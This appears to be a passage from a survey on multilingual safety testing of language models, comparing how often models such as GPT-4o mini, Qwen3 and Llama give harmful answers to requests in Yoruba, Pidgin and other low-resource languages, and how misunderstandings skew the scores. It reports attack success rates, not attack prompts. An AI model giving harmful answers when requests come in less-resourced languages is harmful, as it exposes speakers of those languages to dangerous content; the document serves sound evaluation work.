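| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |

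Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba because it failed to engage with the requests. It understood only 8% of them and refused only 1%. Gemini's low rate is far more reassuring, because it understood 92% and refused more than half. GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests, almost never refused and gave harmful answers to 41%.

Nigerian Pidgin shares many words with English, and most models understood it much better than Yoruba, so the Pidgin results are easier to interpret. Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, and its harmful rate was 28% in Pidgin, compared with 13% in English. Anyanwu and colleagues write that attack success rose for most models in the Nigerian languages, but it rose for only two of the six models in Yoruba, compared with four in Pidgin.

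The labels for whether a model understood a request have problems. Reviewers marked GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the reviewers may have marked many of its refusals as not understood. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests but was marked as understanding 98%. A one-line refusal often doesn't show whether the model understood the request, so a test needs a fixed rule for labeling such refusals.

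A model can give a harmful reply to a request it doesn't understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so dividing the harmful rate by the understanding rate would give a meaningless figure of more than 100%. The model sometimes repeated the request word for word, which could count as harmful if the request contained abuse.

These are older or smaller models. Misunderstanding is much less likely to hide failures in the best current ones, which handle Yoruba far better.

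### Refusals, excuses and unusable answers

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same difference between weaker and stronger models. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a web page that would help. Each model decided whether to open the page, then wrote an answer. The table covers four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and counts only cases where they opened the page.

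| Small open models | English | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Refusals | about 25% | about 25% |
| Unusable answers | 8.2% | 22.0% |

Harmful answers became less common without any increase in refusals. In a separate check, the small models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the four low-resource languages. When they understood the request, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English.

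Four commercial models gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English and 60.7% of the time in the same four languages. Most of the remaining answers were real refusals. A language model sorted the harmless answers into these groups and no person checked the results, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A safety score can also hide failures if it counts only some of the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21.3% of English requests and gave harmful answers in 44.4% of those cases. In Haitian Creole, it opened the page for 73.6% of requests and gave harmful answers in a smaller share of those cases, 36.9%. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives an overall harmful-answer rate of about 9% in English and 27% in Haitian Creole.

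*Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found many replies, especially outside English, that were neither clear refusals nor successful attacks. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, uses the term "robustness-by-failure" for cases where attacks rarely succeed but the model doesn't refuse more often.

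### What a sound comparison has to report

A comparison between languages should start with a count of how many replies were refusals, harmful answers, safe answers, misunderstandings or unusable text, and how many the researchers left out. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% attack success rate in Amharic, less than half its rate in Albanian, therefore describes only the minority of prompts that produced a usable reply.

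Evaluators need to measure separately how well a model understands each language, and harmless requests are a good way to do this. *TukaBench* found that models gave more off-target replies to harmless requests in African languages than in English. Excluding every misunderstood request from the safety score only partly solves the problem, because it leaves a different and probably easier set of requests in each language. Reporting the score both with and without those requests lets readers see how much excluding them changes the result.

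Researchers have to use the same number of attempts in every language and report how they combined the results. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers varied more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at an average rate of 10% in both English and Javanese. In English it gives them to the same 10 of 100 requests every time, while in Javanese every request has a 10% chance of getting one on each attempt. After ten attempts, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is still 10% in English but about 65% in Javanese (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

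Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. A multilingual test should also report it for each language, with separate figures for judging refusal and judging harm. When Zhou and colleagues compared two model judges with human labels on 185 replies, both judges were better at recognising refusals than harmful answers.

Readers also need the raw counts behind each percentage. Gaikwad reports that 24% of the answers to one group of Yoruba requests were unsafe, which is 6 out of 25. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 43%, even if the guard model labelled all six correctly.
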